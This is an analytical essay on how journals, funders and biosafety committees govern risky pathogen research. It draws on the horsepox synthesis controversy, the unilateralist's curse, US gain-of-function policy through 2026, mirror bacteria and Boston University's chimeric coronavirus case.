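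Many of the techniques had also been published already. *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (Noyce and Evans, 2018) cites earlier publications and argues that talented scientists do not need a blueprint.

The complete account was new, because nobody had previously reported the synthesis of any orthopoxvirus, the group that includes both horsepox and variola. Koblentz called the PLOS committee's comparison with polio and influenza misleading, because the horsepox genome is about 28 times as long as polio's and the team had solved several problems in making it. Endy, who declined to identify the most useful parts, said that the paper contained things he would not have known how to do. McFadden maintained that the technical advance was fairly minor. But Evans, defending the project, told NPR that his colleagues could now "go forward and do their experiments",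 which counts against the claim that the paper added nothing. If the paper helped them, it could also help someone with similar skills who wanted to cause harm.

The size of that help is harder to judge. Before the horsepox paper was published, DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall (2017) concluded in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* that such work was technically challenging and would remain so afterwards. But according to the WHO committee's summary, quoted in Defense One's *It's Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* (2017), the work needed no exceptional skill, money or time. Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues explain much of the difference in *Policy Case Study* by noting that the reported six months and $100,000 left out years of earlier research and the knowledge and materials that Evans's laboratory already had. A well-resourced group with experience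 of poxviruses might be able to repeat the work, but most other people could not.

On this evidence, the paper probably made it somewhat easier for a few capable laboratories to re-create smallpox. The PLOS committee's statement is defensible only on a narrow reading of the word "specifically", because Evans had told the WHO that his result showed the same could be done with variola.

Other critics were less concerned with the novelty of the method. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected mainly to the publicity. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt 2018) argued that specialists already knew what DNA synthesis could do, but that news coverage of horsepox explained the possibilities to everyone else. Evans conceded to Kushner that telling people something can be done makes it more accessible. But much of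 the publicity came in July 2017, when no journal had yet accepted the paper. Further rejections would have kept the method out of print for longer, but they could not have undone that publicity.

Tom Inglesby, the director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, questioned the need to publish at all. In *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (2018), he argued that Tonix could have studied horsepox as a vaccine without publishing the method. He also rejected the idea that scientists should create a danger to prove that it exists. Koblentz thought the vaccine itself was unnecessary, because the United States already stockpiled a safer modern one and had signed a contract worth up to $532 million for more.

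Noyce and Evans answered that experts had not agreed whether the world needed another smallpox vaccine, and that synthetic viruses might one day help to treat cancer. Several years later the vaccine was still at an early stage. Medthority (2024) relayed Tonix's announcement of encouraging results in mice and other animals. The benefit the PLOS committee stressed most was therefore real but distant, and did not clearly depend on publishing the method.

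### The arithmetic of venue shopping

Inglesby observed that many journals might reject a dangerous paper but that "it only requires one willing publication to publish it". *Defense One* had predicted in August 2017, after the two rejections, that the horsepox paper would probably be published eventually. That was a reasonable prediction, because a paper's chance of being accepted somewhere rises with each journal that considers it.

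Suppose that authors are willing to try n journals, and that each journal refuses the paper independently with probability q. The probability that all of them refuse is

q × q × … × q = q^n.

If each journal refuses nine times out of ten and the authors try five, the probability that all five refuse is 0.9^5, or about 0.59. The paper has a 41% chance of appearing even though every editor is strongly inclined to reject it. To keep it out of all five with 95% probability, q must be the fifth root of 0.95, which is about 0.99. The required strictness rises with the number of journals:

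| Each journal's chance of refusing | All of 2 refuse | All of 5 refuse | All of 20 refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 82% |

The horsepox paper's publication after earlier rejections is an example of the unilateralist's curse, with journals in place of researchers. By the same formula, if each journal independently has a probability q of rejecting a paper, the chance that at least one of n journals accepts it is 1 − q^n. That chance rises with every journal the authors can try.

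The unilateralist's curse applied to the experiment as well as the paper. Any capable laboratory could have tried to build horsepox, and the leader of the one that did thought that "someone had to bite the bullet and do this".

The weak assumption in this calculation is that journals decide independently. Editors who follow the same rule will tend to reach the same decision. If five journals abide by one shared decision, and that decision is a refusal nine times out of ten, the chance that all five refuse the paper rises from 59% to 90%.

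Shared information has a similar effect. Suppose editors refuse 90% of papers that are too dangerous to publish and 30% of those that are safe enough, and a particular paper is equally likely to be either. A third editor reads it and is inclined to accept. Without other information, that editor should put the chance that it is too dangerous at about 13%. If one earlier journal refused it because of danger, the figure should rise to 30%. If two did, it should rise to 56%, and the editor should hesitate. If the earlier journals refused it for lack of novelty, the figure should stay at 13%. An editor therefore needs to know why other journals refused, as well as how many did.

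Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of their 2016 paper, describe three ways to lift the curse. People can pool their evidence and reasoning. If they cannot communicate, each can allow for the possibility that they are the most optimistic member of the group. In one example, this means going ahead only if the estimated benefit is more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero when two people could act, and more than one standard deviation above zero when four could. Or everyone can defer to one decision-maker or an existing institution, even if they privately disagree. Bostrom and colleagues cite the journals' agreement to screen papers for misuse as an informal convention that may help. But each journal still made its own decision under that agreement, so it did little to remove the independence that venue shopping depends on.

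All of this assumes that the paper should stay unpublished. If it should be published, a second or third journal can correct the first one's mistake. With the same invented figures, five independent journals would all refuse a safe paper about 0.2% of the time, whereas a single shared decision would block it 30% of the time. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay defending people who act without general consent, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Authors' freedom to submit elsewhere protects good research from bad editors, so any remedy should apply to as few papers as possible.

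### What would have closed the gap?

An editor who rejected a paper as dangerous could notify an advisory body shared by journals, which would then advise any other journal that received the paper. Casadevall wanted a national security board that editors could consult for guidance, and Inglesby proposed a national advisory board for the same purpose. The *PLOS ONE* committee did not seek an outside opinion, and such a body would have given it one.

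It would also have drawbacks. Journals normally keep submissions confidential, and a warning passed between editors could turn one person's error into a blacklist. Circulating a description of a hazardous paper also spreads some of the hazardous information. A national body has no authority over foreign journals, and a company can still publish its work in a patent. The outcome would also depend on who sat on the board. If its members had agreed with the PLOS committee, they would have approved publication by the first journal to consult them.

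A common standard would require less administration, since a large publisher can impose one on all its journals. But it would be hard to write one that would have caught this paper. A standard that copied the US list of agents would have missed horsepox at every journal that used it. A general standard would leave the decision to individual judgement, and McFadden and Endy disagreed about what this paper added. Publishers also start from a strong presumption in favour of openness. In its *Dual Use Research of Concern* policy, Springer anticipates that the risks of publishing an otherwise suitable paper will outweigh the benefits "only very rarely". A common standard may therefore lead journals to accept the same papers.

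Inglesby and Esvelt both preferred review before the experiment. Esvelt proposed that experts from several fields, with no conflict of interest, should confidentially examine any plan to synthesise a virus that can infect mammalian cells. These reviewers might have suggested publishing the vaccine results without mentioning where the virus came from, or building a virus of similar size that had no deadly relative. They might also have asked the CDC about its sample. These options were largely gone by the time the manuscript reached a journal.

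Esvelt acknowledged several reasons to resist early review: researchers fear that rivals will take their ideas, companies want secrecy, and some plans would themselves be dangerous to share. Early review also needs someone with the power to require it. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch told the health news outlet STAT that governments have less legal power over work they do not fund, such as the horsepox project.

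The work did receive early review in Canada. Noyce and Evans stressed that they had obtained every institutional approval and that four federal agencies had evaluated the paper at their request. But Evans also told the WHO that the authorities may not have fully appreciated the significance of the steps involved. Inglesby pointed out that the main risk came from information rather than a laboratory accident. An earlier review would have helped only if reviewers had considered misuse and had the authority to change the plan. Even then, Inglesby noted in *Scientists bring back extinct horsepox virus in lab, raising important biosecurity questions* (2017), one country may approve work that another rejects.

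The authors and some of their critics also agreed on tighter control of materials. Noyce and Evans wanted to regulate the products of synthetic biology and intercept what people would need to make a pathogen. DiEuliis and colleagues wanted policies that would make illicit work harder and easier to detect without burdening research in general. Esvelt called for universal screening of DNA orders, because companies with roughly 20% of the market did not screen at the time. Journals could support this by refusing papers that relied on unscreened DNA.

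Screening DNA orders would limit what a reader could do with the published method, whichever journal had printed it. It would probably not have stopped Evans, since a supplier can approve an order from an established laboratory with a legitimate purpose. Esvelt estimated that governments would have to spend about $500 million a year on subsidies to make screened DNA the cheaper choice. He also warned that benchtop machines that make DNA would need built-in controls, because their owners would no longer have to order it.

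## How much can funders stop?

Funders can stop an experiment before it starts, but only if the researchers need their money. Journals usually review work only after it is done, and a rejected manuscript can go to another journal. US government agencies have used their funding to control dangerous biological research since 2012. In July 2026 they went from reviewing the riskiest work to banning federal money for it.

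A funder also has more ways to influence a project than an editor does. It sees the plan first and pays in instalments, so it can ask for changes while they are still easy to make. A researcher who ignores an editor's objections loses one publication in one journal, but one who breaks the conditions of a grant may lose the money for staff and equipment and, under current US rules, access to federal funds for unrelated work. A funder can also require precautions in how researchers release their results.

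The drawback is that the funder has to judge an experiment before it is done. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, points out that researchers often cannot predict a result, which is why they do the experiment. Her remark appears in Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* news report.

### US rules from 2012 to 2025

The 2012 policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC) required federal agencies to look for such research among the projects they funded. A second policy, in 2014, gave universities and other research institutions part of that responsibility. Both policies centred on a limited list of pathogens (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*), so a risky experiment on an unlisted organism could escape them.

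On 17 October 2014 the government went further and stopped funding a class of experiments. Scientists were still arguing about the H5N1 papers, and a few months earlier two government laboratories had had accidents, one with anthrax and the other with bird flu. According to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017), the pause covered projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air.

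The pause on funding gain-of-function research affected few projects. The NIH institute for infectious diseases sent 18 letters about it to 14 institutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's (CRS) *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). In a shorter briefing, CRS (2025) counts 18 affected projects and contracts, 7 of which later received exemptions. When NIH director Francis Collins ended the pause in December 2017, he told reporters that it had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had later funded 10 of them case by case, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. By either count, 11 projects received no exemption.

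The pause held back work that researchers wanted to do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the two H5N1 studies, told CIDRAP that his group had been studying bird flu without live virus and would now propose experiments it could not do during the pause. Ron Fouchier, who led the other, hoped to resubmit proposals that had been approved before the pause and then put on hold. The Dutch export licence had delayed his paper by a few weeks at most, but the loss of American money held up his new proposals for three years.

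The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) replaced the pause with a review framework for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning pathogens that someone had made more transmissible or more virulent and that were likely to spread widely and cause serious disease in people. NIH panels first scored each proposal for scientific merit. They noted any work with these pathogens but did not let it affect their scores. If NIH then wanted to fund such a project, a group from across HHS reviewed it before any funding decision.

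CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* describes the framework's eight criteria. Among other things, the benefits had to justify the risks, the laboratory had to be able to work safely, and there had to be no equally effective but less risky way to answer the question. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for stricter controls, thought the last criterion might exclude nothing. A proposal to test whether a particular strain could evolve to spread between ferrets would always pass, because only the dangerous experiment can answer that question with certainty. Lipsitch considered such questions of little use, because every strain in nature is different. Michael Osterholm, a former member of the NSABB, worried that the framework still did not settle which results researchers could publish openly.

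HHS, the only department to set up a review process under the White House's 2017 guidance, was judging research that its own agencies wanted to fund. The COVID-19 pandemic, whose origin remains disputed, drew attention to this conflict of interest. NIH had funded research on bat coronaviruses by EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Some critics argued that the 2014 pause should have covered one of these studies and that HHS should later have reviewed it under the framework. Others answered that the study had not made a virus more transmissible, since the original virus could already infect human cells. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH, which was judging its own grant, reportedly concluded that neither the pause nor the framework applied.

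In May 2024 the White House combined the rules on DURC and on enhanced pathogens in a single policy. Lipsitch gave it an A minus in the *New York Times* (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get detailed information. Universities had prepared for the policy to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, the White House issued Executive Order 14292, which gave its Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to revise or replace the policy (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). On 7 May, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* that it was no longer accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and would suspend current funding.

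The 120-day deadline passed on 2 September 2025. Later that month, Britschgi (2025) reported in the magazine *Reason* that biosafety advocates feared the administration was backtracking on its promise of real restrictions. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

### What the July 2026 policy requires

Instead of a list of pathogens, the new policy starts from what an experiment might produce, and it applies to any microorganism, toxin or infectious material capable of causing harm. The U.S. Government lists seven outcomes, which in general terms are:

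- making an agent more harmful
- weakening natural immunity or a vaccine against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or better at spreading
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population of people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent

The funding ban applies only if the work could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions, large trade losses in farming, or harm from the spread of information. Agencies can still fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, but the special review is meant to ensure that the project stays out of the banned category.

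If the researcher reports a possible concern in the written attestation, the researcher and the university review panel write a first analysis of risks and benefits before they apply. The university certifies the application under penalty of law. The funding agency then checks the attestations for all the proposals it is considering and looks for risky work that researchers and universities missed.

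If the agency wants to fund a "potential" project, the researcher and the panel must produce a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. The plan must change the experiment to keep it out of the banned category. It may also restrict access to the laboratory, tighten computer security or require the researchers to alert a journal before submitting a manuscript.

The file then goes to the national panel, which the policy calls the independent third-party review body. Its members are to include biologists, doctors, ethicists and specialists in security and law enforcement, and the government must publish their names. Agency heads can request a 30-day review instead of the usual 90-day one for public health or agricultural emergencies and for research critical to national security. If the agency then funds the project, the university panel checks at least once a year that the researcher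 is following the plan.

The national body can also audit negative attestations, in which researchers declare that their work raises no concern. The policy allows it to audit up to 25% of them each year but sets no minimum. If it audited the full 25%, chosen at random, a researcher who made one false attestation a year would have a 25% chance of an audit in the first year and about a 68% chance of at least one audit over four years.

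The penalties, including the five-year loss of eligibility, can apply to a whole institution as well as a researcher, so universities have a strong reason to check compliance themselves. Agencies must also state in each award that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. This term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from those who obtained it dishonestly.

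Under the policy, journals have no comparable duties and are only invited to consider stricter review. Authors have to describe their precautions in a cover letter only if the journal asks. Editors still decide whether to publish, as they did at the time of the H5N1 papers.

### Which deadlines have agencies met?

The timetable matters to researchers with suspended projects, because NIH will lift the suspension only when both the review body and the agencies' guidance are in place.

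| Task | Time allowed | Due date, counted from 20 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the national review body | 90 days | 18 October 2026 |
| Issue guidance to universities, and list the foreign entities of concern | 120 days | 17 November 2026 |
| Set up university panels, and add the new terms to grants | 180 days | 16 January 2027 |

Each date is eight days later if counted from the public release on 28 July, so Huxiu gives 26 October for the review body. The policy also gives two different periods for the guidance, 180 days in its opening section and 120 days in a later one. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period.

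By either count, the first two deadlines have passed. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still described all the flagged projects as paused until NIH had set its own requirements. It is unclear whether the review body has since been set up or the guidance finished. The January deadline for universities is still ahead.

### Is the policy too broad?

Lipsitch, now at Stanford University, told *Science* that the possible ways of applying the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gronvall, quoted in the same article, thinks the government meant to discourage all research related to infectious disease.

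Lipsitch has good reason to complain. Researchers must halt a project if it "has the potential to meet the definition of potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, so they have to judge whether it might count as research that might be dangerous. Every "potential" project needs a risk mitigation plan, but under the policy's definition, this is not a plan for allowing such research to take place. The list of outcomes is also very broad. For example, scientists often adapt a human virus to mice to test vaccines, which changes the virus's range of hosts. Whether the experiment counts as dangerous then depends on someone's view of its consequences for society.

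NIH has already stopped work that few people would call dangerous. In 2025 it suspended 40 projects under the executive order, about half of them involving tuberculosis. The disease spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists do not usually expect it to cause a dangerous outbreak. Others studied the antibodies that protect people against deadly viruses and did not use the viruses directly. NIH later paused at least several more.

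These suspensions came before the new policy, and the review body may release many of the projects. But the policy largely keeps the wording of the executive order, although the government had more than a year to narrow it. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted in May 2025 that experts were calling that wording vague and overly broad.

The American Society for Microbiology objects that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). He also worries that heavy penalties will drive scientists away from valuable work. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous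 Pathogens?* (2026), infection prevention consultant Brenna Doran asked what gap another oversight committee would fill.

In answer to Doran, the government says that agencies should not assess their own projects. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the new policy would stop them from doing so. The government also argues that the possible harm of some experiments clearly outweighs the benefit, and that nobody should do them anywhere. It points out that the policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products or countermeasures against biological weapons.

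Bhattacharya's argument is the strongest part of this case. Only one department adopted the 2017 review system, and NIH decided for itself whether the Wuhan research fell under the rules. An outside body should apply one standard to every agency. It would be more independent if its decisions were binding, because the agency that wants to fund a project currently makes the final decision.

However, an independent panel does not need such a broad definition. The government could have given the new panel the narrower category from 2017, which covered only pathogens likely to spread widely and cause serious illness, and would have excluded most tuberculosis and antibody projects. The argument for the broader definition is that the next dangerous experiment may involve an organism that nobody has thought to list, as happened with horsepox.

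### Would the policy have stopped the horsepox project?

If David Evans had asked a US agency to fund the horsepox project under the 2026 policy, he would probably not have got the money. Re-creating an extinct agent is one of the seven outcomes, and the policy counts harmful information, such as a method that might help someone make smallpox, as a possible consequence. Evans could have argued that horsepox was not extinct, since the CDC had a natural sample. The reviewers would have considered that argument before the experiment began.

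But the ban would not have applied, because Tonix, a private company, paid for the work and Evans did it in Canada.

Some of the policy's other duties apply to whole institutions rather than particular grants. A university that receives US federal life sciences money must check all its life sciences research, whoever pays for it, and report any privately funded projects in either category once a year. If the University of Alberta had such money, it would have had to report the horsepox project. US officials would have known about the project but could not have used the policy to forbid it. The government only encourages universities to stop dangerous work that has other funding. It also encourages institutions that take no federal money to adopt similar oversight, and warns that not doing so may affect their chances of getting federal money later.

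The government acknowledges this limit in the policy's first footnote, which states that "additional statutory action is required" to stop all such research and funding by US entities. A group from several agencies will look at ways to manage the risks of privately funded work. Lipsitch called for restrictions on private money in 2017. In May 2025, the Congressional Research Service found no overarching federal law that covers laboratory safety and security and carries enforceable penalties. The main exception is the select agent programme, which covers only listed organisms and toxins.

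The bills before Congress in 2025 would not have fully closed the gap. GAO, the congressional watchdog, describes two that would have created an independent board to approve federal funding for high-risk research. Neither board would have reviewed a privately funded project like the one Tonix paid for. A third bill would have banned federal research grants to institutions that conduct certain gain-of-function experiments. That might have deterred a university from accepting private money for such work, but not a company that never applied for grants.

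Partial coverage is a serious weakness because of the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that the twenty researchers in the earlier example each run a laboratory, and that fifteen of them depend on one funder, which refuses them all. The chance that at least one of the other five wrongly goes ahead is still 58%, compared with 97% if all twenty had funding. Stopping three-quarters of the laboratories therefore removes less than half the risk. If only one laboratory had other money, the chance would be 16%.

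A funder can also lose influence by refusing to fund work. The 2014 pause affected Fouchier's laboratory because he wanted American money. The 2026 policy bars federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern", a group that includes China. This prevents US agencies from paying for a dangerous experiment there, but they also can no longer attach safety conditions to anything laboratories in those countries do. In other countries, agencies can still fund work if the laboratory meets American standards.

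### Mirror bacteria

A funder's refusal is most likely to stop research that no laboratory can yet do, such as making mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses mainly one form of each, and a mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Scientists fear that it could get past the immune defences of people, animals and plants, because those defences recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules.

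In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to build mirror cells, published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*. They argued that nobody should create such organisms without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and they asked funders to make clear that they would not support the work. They estimated that the first mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away.

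The US government committed in its July 2026 policy not to fund the creation of mirror bacteria. A footnote to the first of the policy's seven outcomes, making an agent more harmful, reads: "This includes creation of mirror organisms." The funding ban applies to every federal agency that supports life sciences research.

The government gave up very little by this refusal. No agency had to abandon a nearly finished experiment, and no patients were waiting for a treatment that depended on a mirror bacterium. The footnote mentions only organisms, so chemists can still make individual mirror-image molecules, some of which may be useful as drugs. Several of the people best placed to do the research had asked for the restriction. With H5N1, by contrast, the experiments were complete and the researchers wanted to publish. NIH also interrupted tuberculosis research already under way.

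Mirror bacteria also suit this kind of control because they would be hard to make. Evans's laboratory built horsepox after one company offered $200,000. A mirror bacterium would probably take several specialist groups years of work. Fewer funders could support a project of that size, and they would have another chance to refuse each time the groups needed more money.

Some scientists think that a ban is premature. They have a point if it discourages useful chemistry, and the policy does not clearly distinguish useful chemistry from dangerous work. Research on the components of a mirror cell might count as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. The review body would then have to decide how close a project could come to making a living organism. That decision will get harder as the techniques improve and more of the steps have medical uses of their own.

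The ban also leaves private and foreign funders free to decide for themselves. According to Huxiu, no government has yet passed a law against making mirror organisms. A company with enough money could still try to make one.

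## What can biosafety committees stop before an experiment begins?

An institutional biosafety committee can refuse an experiment or change how researchers carry it out. At an American university that takes NIH money for genetic engineering research, it can do this regardless of who funds the experiment, whereas the July 2026 funding ban does not forbid privately funded work. But a committee mainly judges whether a laboratory can do the work without an accident, and does not normally consider whether someone could misuse the results.

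### From Asilomar to a condition of funding

Biosafety committees grew out of an agreement among scientists. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and nobody knew what would happen if an engineered organism escaped (Granted, *NIH Wants to Retire the Rulebook Biology Has Used Since 1976*, 2026). In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off some of these experiments. The following February, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk.

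Nobody could enforce that agreement. In 1976 NIH turned its main ideas into guidelines for research with recombinant DNA, and researchers who wanted NIH money had to follow them. Under the current edition (NIH, 2024), if an institution receives any NIH support for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA, all such research there must comply, including projects that others fund.

If a project breaks the rules, NIH can suspend, limit or end its funding for all research of this kind at the university. It can also require the university to get advance approval for every such project. A scientist with a private sponsor may have no NIH grant to lose, but colleagues do, so the university has a strong reason to enforce the rules on everyone.

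### What a committee reviews

A committee needs at least five members with enough combined expertise to assess the research. At least two must have no other connection with the institution and represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. An institution with a high-containment laboratory must appoint a biological safety officer, who inspects laboratories and sits on the committee. Members may not help review a project if they work on it or have a direct financial interest in it.

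The lead researcher first estimates which of four biosafety levels of containment the experiment needs, and sends the committee a protocol describing the work. Members then assess the level, facilities, procedures and staff training themselves. They can approve the protocol, reject it or demand changes. The committee must also review any changes the researcher later wants to make, whereas funders often see only the plan in the grant application.

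The amount of review depends on the risk. Some experiments are exempt, and some low-risk ones can begin as soon as the researcher files a notice. Most experiments that modify a disease-causing organism need the committee's approval first. A few, such as work with genes for the most potent toxins, also need approval from NIH.

NIH's Office of Science Policy oversees the committees. Institutions send it a list of committee members every year and must report violations and significant accidents within 30 days, or immediately for some exposures. NIH does not have to countersign ordinary approvals.

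### Safe to perform, but safe to publish?

Biosafety approval covers accidents, such as an infected technician or an escaped virus, but not biosecurity, which includes the risk that a published result will help someone do harm. The Asilomar organisers left biological weapons off their agenda, and the NIH Guidelines still deal with containment.

Suppose researchers with a secure laboratory, trained staff and a good emergency plan want to find out how a virus could evade a vaccine. A committee can correctly conclude that the experiment is unlikely to infect anyone, and approve it, but a hostile reader might still learn from the finished paper how to defeat the vaccine. The researchers do not have to tell the committee what they intend to publish, and the Guidelines do not include that risk as a reason to refuse a project. Local approval of the horsepox project therefore did not settle whether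 the method should be published. A study done entirely on computers, like the 2025 *Science* paper on DNA screening, would not come before a committee under the Guidelines.

Universities can have their biosafety committees review additional subjects. Older NIH training slides, posted by Cleveland State University (2026), list dual-use research as one that an institution may choose to add. Boston University has a separate subcommittee for dual-use research.

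### How well do committees work?

The same slides count 629 committees, including 268 at academic institutions, 184 at hospitals and clinics, and 90 at companies. To judge them properly, an outsider would need to know how many protocols each one refused or changed, and how many accidents followed. For decades this was hard to find out, because institutions had to release their minutes only on request. NIH says they must now post the minutes of every meeting held since 1 June 2025.

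Some universities have published their biosafety committees' minutes. Boston University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) February 14, 2023 Meeting Agenda* (2023) records a meeting of nearly two and a half hours. The committee approved each of the first five applications with conditions, and nobody voted against any of them. Some of the conditions were demanding. One researcher had to explain how genetically modified mosquitoes would be kept from escaping. Another had to drop plans to work with dengue and Zika viruses, because the only team member with experience of them had withdrawn. The team could apply again after hands-on training. One meeting at one university is little evidence of how other committees act, but it shows that a committee can stop part of a project without rejecting the application.

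Committees also differ in what they examine. The Guidelines cover only recombinant and synthetic genetic material, so a university can choose not to have its committee review work with natural pathogens. Ohio State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) e-Protocol Guidance* (2023) requires a protocol for work with any human pathogen and with human blood, tissue or cell lines.

Dual-use rules are another source of differences between institutions. In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues held a two-day workshop in Reno, Nevada, where 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed the federal policy due to take effect the following May. Participants complained that key terms were not clearly defined and that two institutions could interpret the same rules very differently. The organisers invited people through professional networks, so the workshop is better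 evidence of what experienced staff find difficult than of how common each problem is.

These differences matter most when several laboratories want to run the same experiment. A researcher usually faces only one committee and, unlike an author with a rejected paper, cannot easily take a refused protocol to another. But if scientists at many universities proposed the same unwise experiment, the unilateralist's curse would apply to their committees as it does to journals, and the most lenient committee could approve it.

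### Boston University's chimeric coronavirus

In 2022 Mohsan Saeed, a virologist at Boston University, and his colleagues wanted to know why the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus caused milder disease. They made a chimeric virus by combining Omicron's spike protein with the original strain. They posted a preprint on 14 October, according to Live Science's *Lab-made COVID-19 hybrid sparks controversy*.

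The new virus killed 80% of the mice, which were a breed very sensitive to COVID-19. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times* that the original strain had killed all such mice in earlier research. Omicron killed none, according to Gillum and Vogel (2022). The university could therefore call the virus less dangerous than the original strain, while critics could call it more dangerous than Omicron. The *Daily Mail* put the 80% figure in a headline about a deadly new strain.

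Boston University's biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission had both approved the experiment. But Emily Erbelding, an official at the NIH institute for infectious diseases, said the university should have discussed it with her agency beforehand. NIH began to examine whether the work met the criteria for the federal review of enhanced pathogens introduced in 2017, according to The Hill's *NIH looking into Boston University's COVID-19 research*.

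The university replied that it had no duty to tell NIH because it had paid for the experiment itself. The team's director admitted that the rules were not completely clear, calling the subject "a murky world" (Offord, *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus*).

The preprint made this defence harder because it acknowledged five NIH grants. NIH asked about the grants on 20 October. Waters (2022), the university's head of research, answered five days later that the authors should not have cited three of them. One of the three had helped pay for the system Saeed used to build the virus, but Waters argued that the new experiment was outside that grant's scope. The other two had paid for shared equipment. She promised the university would ask the authors to correct the acknowledgements.

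The public dispute more or less ended there. *Nature* published the study on 11 January 2023 (Achenbach, 2023, *Coronavirus 'chimera' made in lab shows what makes omicron seemingly less deadly*). NIH does not seem to have ruled publicly on whether the experiment needed federal review.

Experts also disagreed about whether the experiment called for federal review. Syra Madad, a member of the NSABB, told the *New York Times* that it appeared to meet the criteria. The virologist Jesse Bloom did not think it particularly risky, because the coronavirus was already everywhere and had evolved well beyond the variants in the study. Some scientists thought federal reviewers would have approved it anyway. Government scientists at the Food and Drug Administration had recently done a similar experiment without such a review. The case is therefore weak evidence that the local committee let through something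 a national panel would have stopped. It does show that whether anyone considered federal review could depend on who funded the work, although the local committee had to review it regardless.

The February 2023 minutes do not name the lead researcher but probably concern the same line of research. They describe a protocol for using chimeric viruses to study why Omicron is milder. The committee had reviewed the protocol several times in recent months and found no additional biosafety concerns, and it renewed the protocol by 14 votes to none. However, the application still contained a statement that the team had no plans to insert mutations into the virus's genome, although the committee had since approved amendments to allow this. Members told the researcher to correct the statement and to keep a list of every modified virus. They also heard that the dual-use subcommittee would pay more specific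 attention to enhanced pathogens.

### NIH's proposed replacement for the Guidelines

NIH announced a Biosafety Modernization Initiative in September 2025. It held six regional listening sessions and received more than 200 comments. In August 2026 it published a draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), and public comments closed on 19 October. The new rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, and would replace the Guidelines. In a separate table, NIH (2026) compares the two sets of rules. The main changes are:

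| | Current Guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Recombinant and synthetic genetic material | Most biological hazards to human health, including natural pathogens and toxins |
| Low-risk projects | No delegated review | One member or a small group may approve some of them |
| NIH's check on institutions | Registration and yearly updates | NIH approves a written assurance for up to four years |
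| Serious incidents | Report within 30 days, or immediately for some exposures | Notify NIH within 24 hours, then report in full within 30 days |
| Public access to incident reports | On request, under freedom of information law | Institutions post them online |

NIH would also have to set the containment level for new or emerging agents that have no recommended level. Some microbiologists had suggested giving local biosafety officers more power instead of requiring NIH approval for certain experiments, according to NIH's summary of a meeting with the American Society for Microbiology (NIH, 2026).

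A new national centre would collect confidential reports of near misses. NIH promises not to use them against an institution's funding unless the incident caused an infection or a release into the environment. This could lead laboratories to report mistakes they now have reason to keep quiet about.

The draft would do much less about misuse. It mentions biosecurity measures "when appropriate", but describes risk assessment as a way to estimate the likelihood and severity of an accidental exposure or release. A committee could still approve an experiment without considering who might read the resulting paper.

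### Laboratories without NIH money

Companies that take no NIH money can choose whether to follow the Guidelines. NIH encourages them to, and some have biosafety committees. The draft policy would apply to every institution with any NIH funding, even if none of that money pays for genetic engineering, but compliance would remain voluntary for everyone else.

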